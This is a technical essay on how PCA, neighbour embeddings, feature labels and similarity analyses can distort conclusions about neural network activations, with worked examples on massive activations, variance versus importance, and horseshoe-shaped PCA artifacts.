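# How low-dimensional plots, feature labels and spatial metaphors distort the study of neural networks

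## How activations become plots and labels

A neural network computes its output in a sequence of layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes on a new list of numbers. The list a layer produces for one input, or for one token (a word or piece of a word that a language model treats as one unit), is an activation vector. Every token's vector at a given layer has the same length, often several thousand numbers, so one can treat each vector as a point in a space with one dimension per number.

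Interpretability research tries to explain what a network does from these internal numbers. Training adjusts the weights without anyone recording what a given number is for, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the description. Nobody can look at a point in 4,096 dimensions, so researchers usually rely on a scatter plot, a short phrase, or a spatial word like "direction" or "circuit". All of these leave out most of the numbers and can suggest patterns that the network does not have or does not use.

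### Choosing inputs and a layer

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model distinguishes true statements from false ones, and writes 300 short sentences, half of them true ("Lima is in Peru") and half false. The model has 32 layers, and each layer produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. At ten tokens a sentence, the full set yields 96,000 of these activation vectors, or nearly 400 million numbers. The researcher keeps only the vector for each sentence's last token at layer 16, which leaves 300 vectors. This reduction happens before any plotting, and readers of the finished plot are unlikely to notice it.

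The choice of layer can change what a plot shows. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compares activations for truthful and hallucinated answers in three models. For each model and dataset, it plots the layer with the highest separation ratio, which is the distance between the centres of the two groups divided by the average spread within a group. For Llama-3.1-8B on one set of questions, that layer was block 14, where a trained classifier also detected truthfulness best. On a different dataset, the ratio peaked at block 0. In such early blocks, the positions of the points depend mostly on token identity, and the truthful and hallucinated points overlap heavily. A researcher who uses a reasonable numerical rule to choose a layer can therefore end up plotting one where the groups differ mainly in wording.

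The choice of sentences matters as much. Suppose the researcher produced most of the false statements by inserting "not" ("Paris is not in France"). Falsehood and the word "not" then almost always occur together, so a reader can hardly tell which of the two a plot of these 300 vectors shows.

### Projecting to two dimensions

A projection gives each high-dimensional point a few coordinates. The standard linear method is principal component analysis (PCA). It subtracts the average vector from the data, finds the direction along which the data vary most, then finds the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are called components, and a two-dimensional plot uses the first two. A component's explained variance is its share of the total variance. No other linear projection to two dimensions retains more variance than the first two components.

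Neighbour embeddings, such as t-SNE and UMAP, record which points are close together in the original space, then move dots around the page until neighbours sit together and other points sit apart. They do not preserve most of the larger distances.

A plot can retain little of the data it shows. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review by 21 specialists (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), plots 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia. A language model first turned each paragraph into a vector of 768 numbers. The first two principal components held 6.6% of the variance, and the PCA plot was a blur. UMAP and t-SNE, given the same vectors, produced dozens of clusters that matched topics such as video games and mathematics.

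*The Shape of Addition* (2026), a study of arithmetic in language models, reports a similar contrast. Two components with 9.76% and 8.22% of the variance show only clusters for digits, while UMAP and t-SNE both show strands inside the clusters, which the paper connects with carrying. The paper takes the agreement of the two methods as confirmation that the strands are not an artifact of one algorithm. The agreement is some evidence, but less than it might seem, because the methods are closely related and could share a fault. De Bodt and colleagues describe them as members of one family that differ mainly in how strongly neighbouring points attract each other.

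Chance also affects how a plot looks. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) reduced 4,096-dimensional activations from a LLaMa model to 512 dimensions with PCA and then to a plot with UMAP, which gives a different result on each run. The main division, between the outputs of two kinds of layer component, appeared every time, but in some runs a few stray points squeezed nearly everything else into a small patch. The paper ruled out one possible cause, vectors of almost zero length, which point in arbitrary directions.

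### Naming what appears

In the invented case, the researcher's plot shows two clouds. The researcher reads a dozen sentences from each and writes "true" beside one and "false" beside the other. Those two words now summarize 300 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. Software can also do this step. In the Wikipedia example, an algorithm found clusters in the UMAP plot and a language model named them. De Bodt and colleagues warn that those clusters only annotate the plot and should not be used in later analysis.

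Researchers also name things without drawing a plot, and the vocabulary for this recurs throughout the field. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, for instance that a text is in French (the word has other uses as well). A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

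$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a direction in the dictionary, and nearly all the strengths $f_i(x)$ are zero for any one input. The dictionary can have many more entries than $x$ has dimensions, which fits the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions (superposition). Each entry is called a latent. Researchers hope that latents correspond to features, but they keep the separate word because a given latent may not. A label is a short description of a latent, written by a person or a language model, usually after reading the texts on which the latent is most active.

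To build a probe, a researcher picks a property in advance, such as truth, and trains a simple classifier to predict it from activation vectors. If the classifier succeeds, the vectors carry information correlated with the property, but the network may not use that information, as Sharkey and colleagues stress.

To find out whether it does, researchers need an intervention, a deliberate change to activations during a run. In patching, they copy activations from one run into another. They might take activations from "the capital of Italy is", insert them while the model processes "the capital of France is", and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome.

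### Why a flat picture must lose something

If the activation vectors of four unrelated sentences all lie at distance 1 from each other, a flat plot cannot show all of those distances correctly. Once two points are drawn 1 apart, any point at distance 1 from both must lie where the circles of radius 1 around them cross. The circles cross at only two places, which are √3, or about 1.73, apart, so the third and fourth points cannot also be at distance 1 from each other. A plane holds at most three equidistant points, four need three dimensions (they form a tetrahedron), and $n+1$ need $n$. If one of the $n+1$ points is at the origin, the other $n$ are vectors of length 1 whose inner products with each other are all ½. Such vectors are linearly independent, so they span $n$ dimensions.

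Three hundred mutually unrelated sentences would thus need 299 dimensions, well within the model's 4,096. A two-dimensional plot must place some pairs closer together than others, and readers will naturally assume that the closer pairs are related.

In high dimensions, distances between points are normally close to equal. The cosine between two vectors, their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For two random directions in $n$ dimensions, it has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$. *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) derives this by taking both vectors to have length 1 and turning the axes so that the first vector lies along axis one. The cosine is then the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's $n$ coordinates add up to 1, and its direction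 is random, so each square has the same average, $1/n$. Each coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{n}$.

For $n$ = 4,096, the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/64, or about 0.016, so a typical random pair is within a degree or so of perpendicular. In a plane, the standard deviation is 0.71 and all angles are equally likely. Two random vectors of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions are also about 1.41 apart, give or take 0.01, so a set of them is nearly equidistant, an arrangement that cannot be drawn on a flat page. De Bodt and colleagues applied multidimensional scaling, which is meant to reproduce all the distances at once, to the Wikipedia paragraphs and got a shapeless cloud because the distances were all so similar.

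Drawings also give people poor intuition about angles in high-dimensional spaces. A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to 84 degrees, which looks close to a right angle on paper. In 4,096 dimensions, however, it is more than six standard deviations from zero, the average cosine between random vectors. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses this reasoning to set a threshold. For vectors of 768 numbers, the standard deviation is 0.036, so the study counts a cosine beyond about 0.108, or three standard deviations, as more than chance.

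The result does not carry over directly to real activations. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) notes that it concerns centred vectors, whose average is zero. If every vector in a set consists of one shared offset plus a random part of equal length, the typical cosine is about 0.5, and a researcher who has not subtracted the average will find that all the vectors look similar.

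Even if a t-SNE or UMAP plot has to preserve only neighbourhoods, not distances, two dimensions can be too few. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) studies this weaker requirement, under which neighbours must be closer together than some threshold and non-neighbours must be at least a set fraction of that threshold apart. This is hard to satisfy when a point has many neighbours that are not neighbours of each other. If the fraction is 1, a plane can fit at most five such neighbours around the point, because any two must be more than 60 degrees apart as seen from it.

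Snoeck and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions required for nearly all possible neighbour patterns grows with the logarithm of the number of points, in any metric space. The requirement is much higher in ordinary Euclidean space with the strict threshold. They cite an older theorem showing that nearly all patterns on $n$ points then need at least about $n/15$ dimensions, or 20 for the 300 sentences.

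I would not read this as a proof that every plot is wrong, and neither does the mathematics require it.

In "nearly all patterns", every possible arrangement of neighbours counts equally, and most of these arrangements look like noise. Chains, rings and tight, separate groups fit easily into a few dimensions. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that plots are faithful, but the plot of a particular dataset may still be faithful.

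### Structure lost, structure added, structure misnamed

Three different things can go wrong between the activations and the caption, and they call for different remedies.

A plot can also hide structure. The model in the invented case might separate true from false along a direction that carries little of the variance. The first two principal components would then miss it, the clouds would overlap, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't separate the two. Another projection or a probe may recover what the first plot missed. In *The Shape of Addition*, for example, UMAP clearly shows strands that are invisible in PCA.

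A plot can also show structure that the data lack. If the 300 vectors formed a continuous band, a neighbour embedding might still break it into separate clusters. De Bodt and colleagues describe a similar case in plots of 3,450 human genotypes, where a child of parents from different continents may appear inside one cluster when the child's true position is between two. The plot then exaggerates the gap between the clusters. It is useful to compare such a plot with one made by the same procedure from data known to have no clusters.

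The structure can also be real but have the wrong label. Suppose the researcher's two clouds exist in the full 4,096 dimensions and appear in every projection, but one contains sentences with "not" and the other contains sentences without it. The plot is accurate, so improving it will not expose the mistake. Only new sentences can do that, such as true ones with "not" and false ones without it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that reading the inputs with the highest activations often yields a plausible explanation even for an arbitrarily chosen direction.

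### Offert's argument about translation

The media scholar Fabian Offert made a more general case against trusting such pictures before most of the current tools existed. In *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017), he argues that a person has to see a model to understand it intuitively, and that someone must first translate the model into human terms to make it visible. The viewer's interpretation therefore depends on an earlier, technical one.

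Dimensionality reduction is one such translation. Offert grants that the damage has a calculable limit, and cites the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which a random projection to enough dimensions nearly preserves all distances. But that usually takes far more than two dimensions. By the formula in Bandeira and colleagues, it takes about 660 to guarantee that every squared distance among a million points stays within 50% of its true value.

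The other translation is regularization, which Offert illustrates with image networks. To picture what a neuron responds to, researchers adjust an image's pixels until the neuron's activation is as high as possible. On its own, this procedure tends to produce meaningless high-frequency patterns, so researchers add a constraint that favours natural-looking images. Recognisable shapes then emerge, but some of what makes them recognisable comes from the constraint.

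Offert claims more broadly that a network's internal states are "non-concepts" with no equivalent in human experience, so people can describe them only in terms of what they are not. For example, word embeddings represent words as vectors, and software can use them to look for the word that relates to "woman" as "king" relates to "man". The calculation gives a point in space, and the software lists the words nearest to it, but the point itself may fall between all of them.

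This claim goes further than the argument about translation, and the evidence for it is mixed. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) share the premise that human and machine concepts differ. They discuss the "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and argue that people may assume from the name that it matches human sentiment, which nobody has established. They also cite work in which researchers extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, which suggests that people can learn at least some unfamiliar machine concepts. Hewitt and colleagues propose new words for such concepts, but concede to critics that a long description in existing words might also work, though less conveniently.

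Offert advised against using a single image to represent a model's internal state and recommended showing many. The LLaMa study did something similar, printing fifteen plots, one for each pair of six principal components, and six separate UMAP runs. De Bodt and colleagues defend plots and compare them to microscopes. They report that their own plots helped them find duplicated samples, wrong labels and unexpected clusters of retracted papers, but they treat such findings as hypotheses that a separate test has to confirm.

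## Why the largest principal components need not matter most

PCA starts from activation vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$, subtracts their mean $\mu$, and forms the covariance matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} (x_j-\mu)(x_j-\mu)^\top .$$

The variance of the data along a direction $u$ of length 1 is $u^\top C u$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix. Setting the gradient of $u^\top C u - \lambda(u^\top u - 1)$ to zero gives $Cu = \lambda u$, so the direction with the largest variance is an eigenvector of $C$, and the variance along it is the eigenvalue $\lambda$. The principal components are therefore the eigenvectors of $C$ in decreasing order of eigenvalue, and keeping only the top $k$ gives a mean squared reconstruction error equal to the sum of the discarded eigenvalues.

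Principal component analysis uses only the activation vectors, not the weights of the later layers, which determine what the network does with those vectors. Anyone who treats the first components as the network's main variables therefore assumes that directions with more variance matter more to the computation.

A principal component with little variance can still carry a whole feature. Suppose a layer with two units represents one binary feature as +3 or −3 on the first axis and an independent one as +1 or −1 on the second, with all values equally likely. The variances are 9 and 1, so the shares are 90% and 10%. A linear readout that multiplies the first coordinate by ⅓ and the second by 1 recovers both features perfectly. An analyst who keeps only the first component keeps 90% of the variance but loses the second feature. The shares also depend on scale. Multiplying the second coordinate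 by 10 and dividing its readout weight by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged, but raises the second feature's share of the variance to 92%.

*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) defines a direction's importance as its variance times the output's sensitivity to it. If sensitivity is the squared readout weight, the two features in the example are equally important, because the first has importance 9 × ⅑ = 1 and the second has 1 × 1 = 1.

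Variance still matters when there is noise. If random noise with standard deviation 1 is added to both coordinates, the readout gets the second feature wrong about 16% of the time and the first about 0.1% of the time. A network exposed to noise can therefore benefit from representing some features at a larger scale.

### A network with one easy and one hard feature

An experiment in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* helps show whether trained networks behave like the two-unit example. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small four-layer network to compute two features of strings of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The other 27 digits were noise. The trained network computed both features perfectly on new strings. Each feature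 had its own output, so the two played the same role once computed.

For the last layer before the outputs, the team then used linear regression to predict each unit's activation from a feature's value, and measured the proportion of total variance this explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a perspective paper for neuroscientists, reports over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one. On a plot of the first two principal components, the points form two clusters that match the easy feature, with both values of the hard feature mixed together in each, so a reader would conclude that the network does something very simple.

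When Lampinen and colleagues kept only two components, the network still got the easy feature right every time, but its answers on the hard feature were at chance with fewer than four. When they trained networks on more easy features, the hard one moved to later components. The number of components an analyst needs therefore depends on what else the network has learned, which is usually unknown outside such an experiment.

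The team tested whether the network used the 5% or merely produced it as a by-product. They took the difference between the activations predicted with a feature present and with it absent, and added or subtracted multiples of that difference during a run. For every input, they could flip the network's answer on either feature without changing its answer on the other, unless the shift was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller shift. The same is true in the two-unit example, where a shift of just over 1 flips the second feature and the first takes a shift of just over 3.

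Lampinen and colleagues traced the gap in explained variance between the easy and hard features to two causes, one of which is the order in which the network learns them. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, and the variance that feature explained kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was improving on the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

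The other cause is that a nonlinear feature can have several encodings that no linear map converts into each other. The simplest case is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Network A below computes "at least one" and "both", then subtracts the second from the first. Network B computes "only the first" and "only the second", then adds them.

| Inputs | XOR | Network A (at least one, both) | Network B (only first, only second) |
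|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

Network A gives the two middle rows the same vector, and network B gives the top and bottom rows the same vector. Each loses a distinction that the other keeps, so no function, linear or not, can convert either network's vectors into the other's. If a network mixes several such encodings, the variance due to the hard feature is spread over many directions, and a regression on the feature's value alone captures only part of it. The team therefore ran a second regression on all 16 patterns of the four relevant digits, which captures any encoding built from those digits. This closed the gap only when the network had also learned the hard feature first, and in some of those cases the hard feature explained slightly more variance than the easy one.

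Difficulty is not the only thing that affects how much variance a feature explains. Features present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half. In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, features that the model had to report earlier in its output explained more, as did features with more possible values. The bias towards easy features can also reverse. Plain convolutional networks represented the colour of a single object most strongly, but ResNets, image networks with connections that skip layers, represented its shape most strongly, even though colour was still the easiest feature to learn. Training with Adam, a common method, and moderate dropout (switching off random units during training) produced a slight bias towards the hard feature. These were small models trained on artificial data, but Lampinen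 and colleagues cite compatible findings from a network trained on ordinary photographs. I see no way to derive a general correction factor from these results.

### Comparing networks by their distances

Researchers often want to compare two networks, or a network and a brain, whose units do not correspond. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances instead of individual units. The analyst gives both systems the same stimuli, measures the distance between each system's activation vectors for every pair of stimuli, and correlates the two lists of distances.

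The average squared distance between two randomly drawn vectors is twice the total variance. In the two-unit example, that average is 20, and the larger feature contributes 18.

Lampinen and colleagues compared five networks for each combination of features. Networks trained on both features looked very similar to those trained on the easy one alone and very different from those trained on the hard one alone. Networks trained only on the hard feature were not especially similar even to each other. In some comparisons, networks trained on the same hard features were less similar to each other than to networks trained only on easy features of the same inputs. Using cosine distance instead of Euclidean distance gave similar results.

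The XOR table shows how this can happen between two networks that compute the same function. In network A, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) are at distance 0, and the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) are at distance √2. In network B, these two values are swapped. The other four distances are 1 in both networks. The correlation between the two networks' lists of distances is −0.79.

When neuroscientists score a model by how well it predicts brain activity, they often take how well one person's activity predicts another's as the best score a model could reach, and treat the activity left unpredicted as noise. Lampinen and colleagues point out that some of this unpredicted activity may be computation that both brains perform but encode in incompatible ways.

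### Homomorphic encryption

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as the extreme case of how far a representation's appearance can differ from its function. These schemes let a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. A toy version for addition hides 3 by adding a secret random number, 58, and hides 4 by adding another, 71, keeping only the last two digits of any result. The hidden numbers are 61 and 75. Anyone can add them to get 36, which reveals nothing about 3 or 4. Someone who knows the secret numbers adds them to get 29, again keeping two digits, and subtracts that from 36 to get 7. Full schemes extend this to any calculation built from additions and multiplications, and every intermediate result stays encrypted.

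A network that worked this way would perform an orderly computation, yet PCA plots, RSA and simple probes would reveal no sign of the variables in its activations. Nobody has found a trained network that works this way. Lampinen and colleagues note that such computation is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that practical constraints may push brains and networks towards simpler formats. The case shows only that, in principle, failing to find a variable in the activations does not prove that the system does not use it.

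### Large dimensions with little effect

Variance can overstate a feature's importance as well as understate it, and in language models the overstatement can be dramatic.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, examined four models with 768 dimensions per layer. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so they could measure each dimension's contribution to the average cosine between random tokens. One to five "rogue dimensions" dominated this average. In two late layers of one model, XLNet, a single dimension contributed 99% or more. The top dimension in XLNet's final layer averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If that dimension were fixed at 180, two tokens with nothing else in common would have a cosine of about 0.99.

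Earlier work had concluded from such cosines that the last layers of these models contain little information about word meaning. Timkey and van Schijndel standardized each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The late layers then matched human judgements of word similarity about as well as the middle layers, if not better. They also set single dimensions to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the final layers of XLNet and GPT-2, removing the dimensions that dominated the cosine barely changed the predictions. The mismatch between a dimension's influence on the cosine and its effect on predictions was milder in BERT.

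Some outliers occur on only a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that in one layer of LLaMA2-7B the largest value was about 2,600, while the median magnitude was 0.2. Each text had at most four of these extreme values, always in the same two dimensions, on the first token and the first full stop or line break.

A few values like these can dominate a PCA. Suppose one token in a hundred has the value 2,500 in some dimension where the other tokens are near 0, and every other dimension of a 4,096-dimensional layer has a standard deviation of 0.5. The outlier dimension then has a variance of about 62,000, against about 1,000 for all the other dimensions combined. The first component explains 98% of the variance but only shows whether a token has the outlier value.

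Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove a general version. Stack a text's token vectors, without centring them, as the rows of a matrix. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector, $R$ the sum of the other squared lengths, and $\alpha$ the share of $R$ that lies along the first token's direction. The matrix's largest squared singular value $\sigma_1^2$ is the most that the squared projections onto any one direction can add up to. The first token's own direction already gives $M + \alpha R$, so

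$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R .$$

When $M$ is much larger than $R$, the layer looks almost one-dimensional, however varied the other tokens are. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested this in LLaMA3 8B by removing what the first layer's feed-forward block (the part that processes each token separately) added to the first token. The huge vector then never formed, and the later layers did not look compressed. The researchers still regard compression as a real stage of the model's processing. We can't tell from the inequality whether they are right, because it holds whatever the other tokens contain.

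When Sun and colleagues set the four large values in LLaMA2-7B to zero, the model's average accuracy on a set of tests fell from 69% to 37%. When they instead set each value to its average over many texts, accuracy stayed at 69%. The model can therefore maintain its accuracy on these tests without the variation in these values, as long as their averages are kept.

Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, reports something similar for GPT-2's final layer, where two directions carry 90% of the variance. Removing the variation along them while preserving the mean did not worsen the model's predictions. Keeping only 32 components, which carry 99% of the variance, raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 29 to 269. Quemy also pushed the activations a fixed distance along different directions and measured the change in the predicted word probabilities.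 The change was 0.12 for the eight directions of highest variance, 0.56 for random directions, and 6.0 for directions chosen by their effect on the output. Quemy suggests that the top directions are the massive activations again, but describes them as nearly constant across tokens. That sounds closer to what Sun and colleagues call outlier features, which are large across many tokens. In the two models Sun and colleagues checked, these features did not overlap with the massive dimensions.

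*Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how a coordinate can stay so large with so little direct influence. The study examined the weights of three Llama-type models and one Qwen3 model. Most of the matrices through which later blocks take in the activation vector respond unusually weakly to the massive coordinates, a property the team calls "read-blindness", while the blocks' output matrices keep adding to those coordinates. When the team trained a model in which one of the input matrices could not become read-blind, other parts compensated and the massive activations persisted.

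Zeroing the massive activations wrecks the model, probably because of normalization. Each block first divides the vector by its length, so one huge coordinate shrinks all the others. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that this gives later blocks a nearly constant input for tokens with massive activations, which works like a built-in parameter. Changing the normalization suppressed the massive activations without making the model worse at predicting text. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) instead added a separate protected channel for the model's answer, but the massive activations reappeared inside it.

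Analysts now often correct for outliers before an analysis. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), for instance, drops the five dimensions with the highest variance before computing a similarity score related to RSA. But removing outlier dimensions can also remove a real function. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) reports that outlier dimensions in the last layer of many models help predict common words.

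The choice of tokens may matter as much as the correction. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that activations in Llama-3-8B reach only 30 to 40 and that capturing most of the variance takes hundreds of components. But Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found an enormous first-token vector in the same model. These findings would be compatible if *Model Internal Sleuthing* left out the first token, though I have not seen this confirmed.

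### What high variance can still show

The top components are still useful. In Quemy's GPT-2 experiment, keeping 32 principal components gave a perplexity of 269, which is bad, but keeping 32 random directions gave about 29,000. In the final layers of the Pythia and Qwen models, where no small group of directions dominates, components chosen by variance preserved predictions about as well as directions chosen by their effect on the output. The paper's title therefore fits GPT-2 better than it fits the Pythia and Qwen models. Two dimensions are too few in any case, because all six models needed roughly 70–90% of the layer's dimensions to stay within 5% of their normal perplexity.

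*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for a recurrent network trained to stop at a rewarded location. Holding individual components fixed showed that the first, second and fourth were necessary for the task. But fixing the sixth, which accounted for 4.1% of the variance, also cut performance without cues by 93%.

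One could also object to the word "bias" on the grounds that variance reflects something real about the network. Linear and nonlinear features require different computations, and the difference in variance determines how large a disturbance must be to change an answer. It also affects later learning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the network's activations, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy feature, even though both features were equally and highly predictive of the label.

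Lampinen and colleagues are sympathetic to the objection and answer that their main concern is the inferences people draw. I think they are right. An analyst can correctly say that the easy feature is strongly represented, but would be wrong to conclude that the network computes little else. The same goes for RSA, where the two-feature networks resemble the easy-only networks because they do share a computation. On this account, high-variance features are usually worth finding, but a list of them may be far from complete, and researchers who keep looking where the signal is strongest may not notice what they have missed.

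Rescaling every direction to equal variance would not solve the problem, because it would amplify noise, and in the two-feature network all but two dimensions of the last layer are irrelevant to the output. SAEs also favour features with high variance, because their training minimizes squared reconstruction error. Interventions can confirm that a feature matters, but researchers usually choose what to intervene on from a PCA, a regression or a clustering, so features that those methods miss don't get tested. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from behaviour, by listing what the system can do as completely as possible and then checking which of those abilities the known features explain. In the two-feature network, this would show that a feature was missing, because the easy feature cannot explain how the network gets the hard answers right.

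## Curves and circles in PCA plots

In many PCA plots, the points lie along a smooth curve such as an arch, a wave or a closed ring. PCA produces arches and waves from almost any data in which each point resembles the ones just before and after it, so a curve of this kind is not by itself a discovery about the network. A ring requires slightly more structure in the data. Several of the rings found in language models are real, though it is less clear what the models do with them.

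### Why a random walk looks like a parabola

Researchers had recorded a network's weights at many moments during training, applied PCA to the recordings, and found most of the variance in two components. To find out whether this was meaningful, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA produces when applied to a random walk, in which each position is the previous position plus a random step.

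Take a walk of $n$ steps in a space with far more than $n$ dimensions, and let the squared length of a step average 1. Two different steps are then nearly perpendicular, so their inner product is close to 0. If $R$ is the matrix with one step per row, then $RR^\top \approx I$. Let $X$ be the matrix with one position per row. Each step is the difference between two successive positions, so $SX = R$, where $S$ has 1s on its diagonal and −1s just below it. Solving for $X$ gives

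$$XX^\top = S^{-1}RR^\top S^{-\top} \approx (S^\top S)^{-1}.$$

The entries of $XX^\top$ are the inner products between positions. After centring, each eigenvector of this matrix lists the coordinates of all the positions along one principal component, up to a scale factor. A matrix and its inverse have the same eigenvectors, so it is enough to find those of $S^\top S$, which has 2s on its diagonal and −1s on either side. It acts on a sequence $u_t$ as follows:

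$$(S^\top S\,u)_t = 2u_t - u_{t-1} - u_{t+1}.$$

Now try $u_t = \cos(\pi k t/n)$ for a whole number $k$. Because $\cos(a-b)+\cos(a+b) = 2\cos a\cos b$, the right-hand side equals $2[1-\cos(\pi k/n)]\,u_t$. The cosine is therefore an eigenvector, apart from a correction at the two ends of the walk that becomes negligible as the walk gets longer. Its average is almost zero, so centring leaves it alone. The variance along component $k$ is proportional to the reciprocal of the bracketed factor, which for a long walk is proportional to $1/k^2$. Since the sum of $1/k^2$ over all $k$ is $\pi^2/6$, the share of component $k$ is

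$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2k^2},$$

or about 61%, 15% and 7% for the first three.

The first two coordinates at time $t$ are thus $\cos(\pi t/n)$ and $\cos(2\pi t/n)$, each times a constant. If $x$ is the first cosine and $y$ the second, the double-angle formula gives $y = 2x^2-1$, a parabola that turns halfway through the walk. Plotting the third component against the first gives the cubic $4x^3-3x$. Such plots of one sinusoid against another are called Lissajous curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the projections matched the predicted curves closely.

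The walk behaves the same way at its halfway point as everywhere else. Its first and second halves are sums of different random steps, so they are nearly perpendicular, and the start, middle and end form a nearly right-angled triangle. The same is true of any shorter stretch, so if an analyst recorded only the first half of the walk, the turning point in the plot would move to the quarter mark of the original walk.

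The team then trained ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million weights, and applied PCA to its path through weight space. The projections from the middle of training looked almost identical to those of a random walk, except that the first component explained more of the variance, as it would for a walk with a steady drift. A parabola with three quarters of the variance in two components is therefore poor evidence that training follows a simple low-dimensional path. The resemblance also doesn't show that training is random, since very different processes can produce the same curve.

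### Horseshoes and phantom oscillations

Statisticians knew this arch long before anyone applied PCA to neural networks. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) trace its discovery to David Kendall, who in 1970 was working on seriation, the problem of putting archaeological finds in order. The arch is common in ecology, where it is called the horseshoe effect. Diaconis and colleagues cite an analysis of 10-kilometre squares across Belgium that produced "an extraordinary horseshoe effect" that closely followed altitude.

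A common cause of these curves is a distance measure that is accurate only at short range. Goel (2007) found horseshoe-shaped curves when he applied multidimensional scaling to votes in the 2005 US House of Representatives, and showed that they arise when the data have a hidden order and only the distances between nearby points are accurate. EMBL's *Horseshoes in multi-dimensional scaling* demonstrates the effect by capping the large distances in a simple set of points. For example, if three points lie at 0, 5 and 10 on a line and measured distances are capped at 5, every pair appears to be 5 apart, so the best plot of the line is an equilateral triangle.

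Activation vectors can easily meet this condition, since those of unrelated texts are nearly equidistant.

The order of the points along a horseshoe is usually correct, so the method is useful for dating. But the second axis separates the middle of the order from both ends in every horseshoe, so an analyst who names it "moderate versus extreme" has only described the bend. If the underlying order has one dimension, the second axis does not represent a separate factor.

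The waves in the higher components have also misled people. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023), a paper on neuroscience data, showed that PCA can produce sinusoidal patterns from data without oscillations. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) lists the causes as noise, smoothness over time or space, and small shifts between observations. It also describes the usual signature, in which each component has its own frequency and lower frequencies explain more variance.

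Suppose every recording contains the same single bump $f(t)$, slightly early in some and slightly late in others. A recording shifted by a small $\delta$ is approximately $f(t)+\delta f'(t)$. Subtracting the average leaves $\delta f'(t)$, so the first component is the slope of the bump, which goes up and then down. This looks like one cycle of an oscillation, although every recording has only a bump. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording's (2023) commentary on Shinn's paper, attributes the problem to what PCA optimizes, which need not match the most intuitive explanation of the data.

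Researchers can still learn from such curves if they can check them against something else. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained small transformers to continue sequences of number pairs generated by a hidden linear rule. A model can solve this task with a method that works for any rule (ridge regression), or it can memorize the rules in its training set. The team recorded each model's predictions on 512 fixed sequences throughout training and applied PCA to all the models' predictions together. For models trained on an intermediate number of rules, the path in the PCA plot first bent towards ridge regression and then turned towards memorization.

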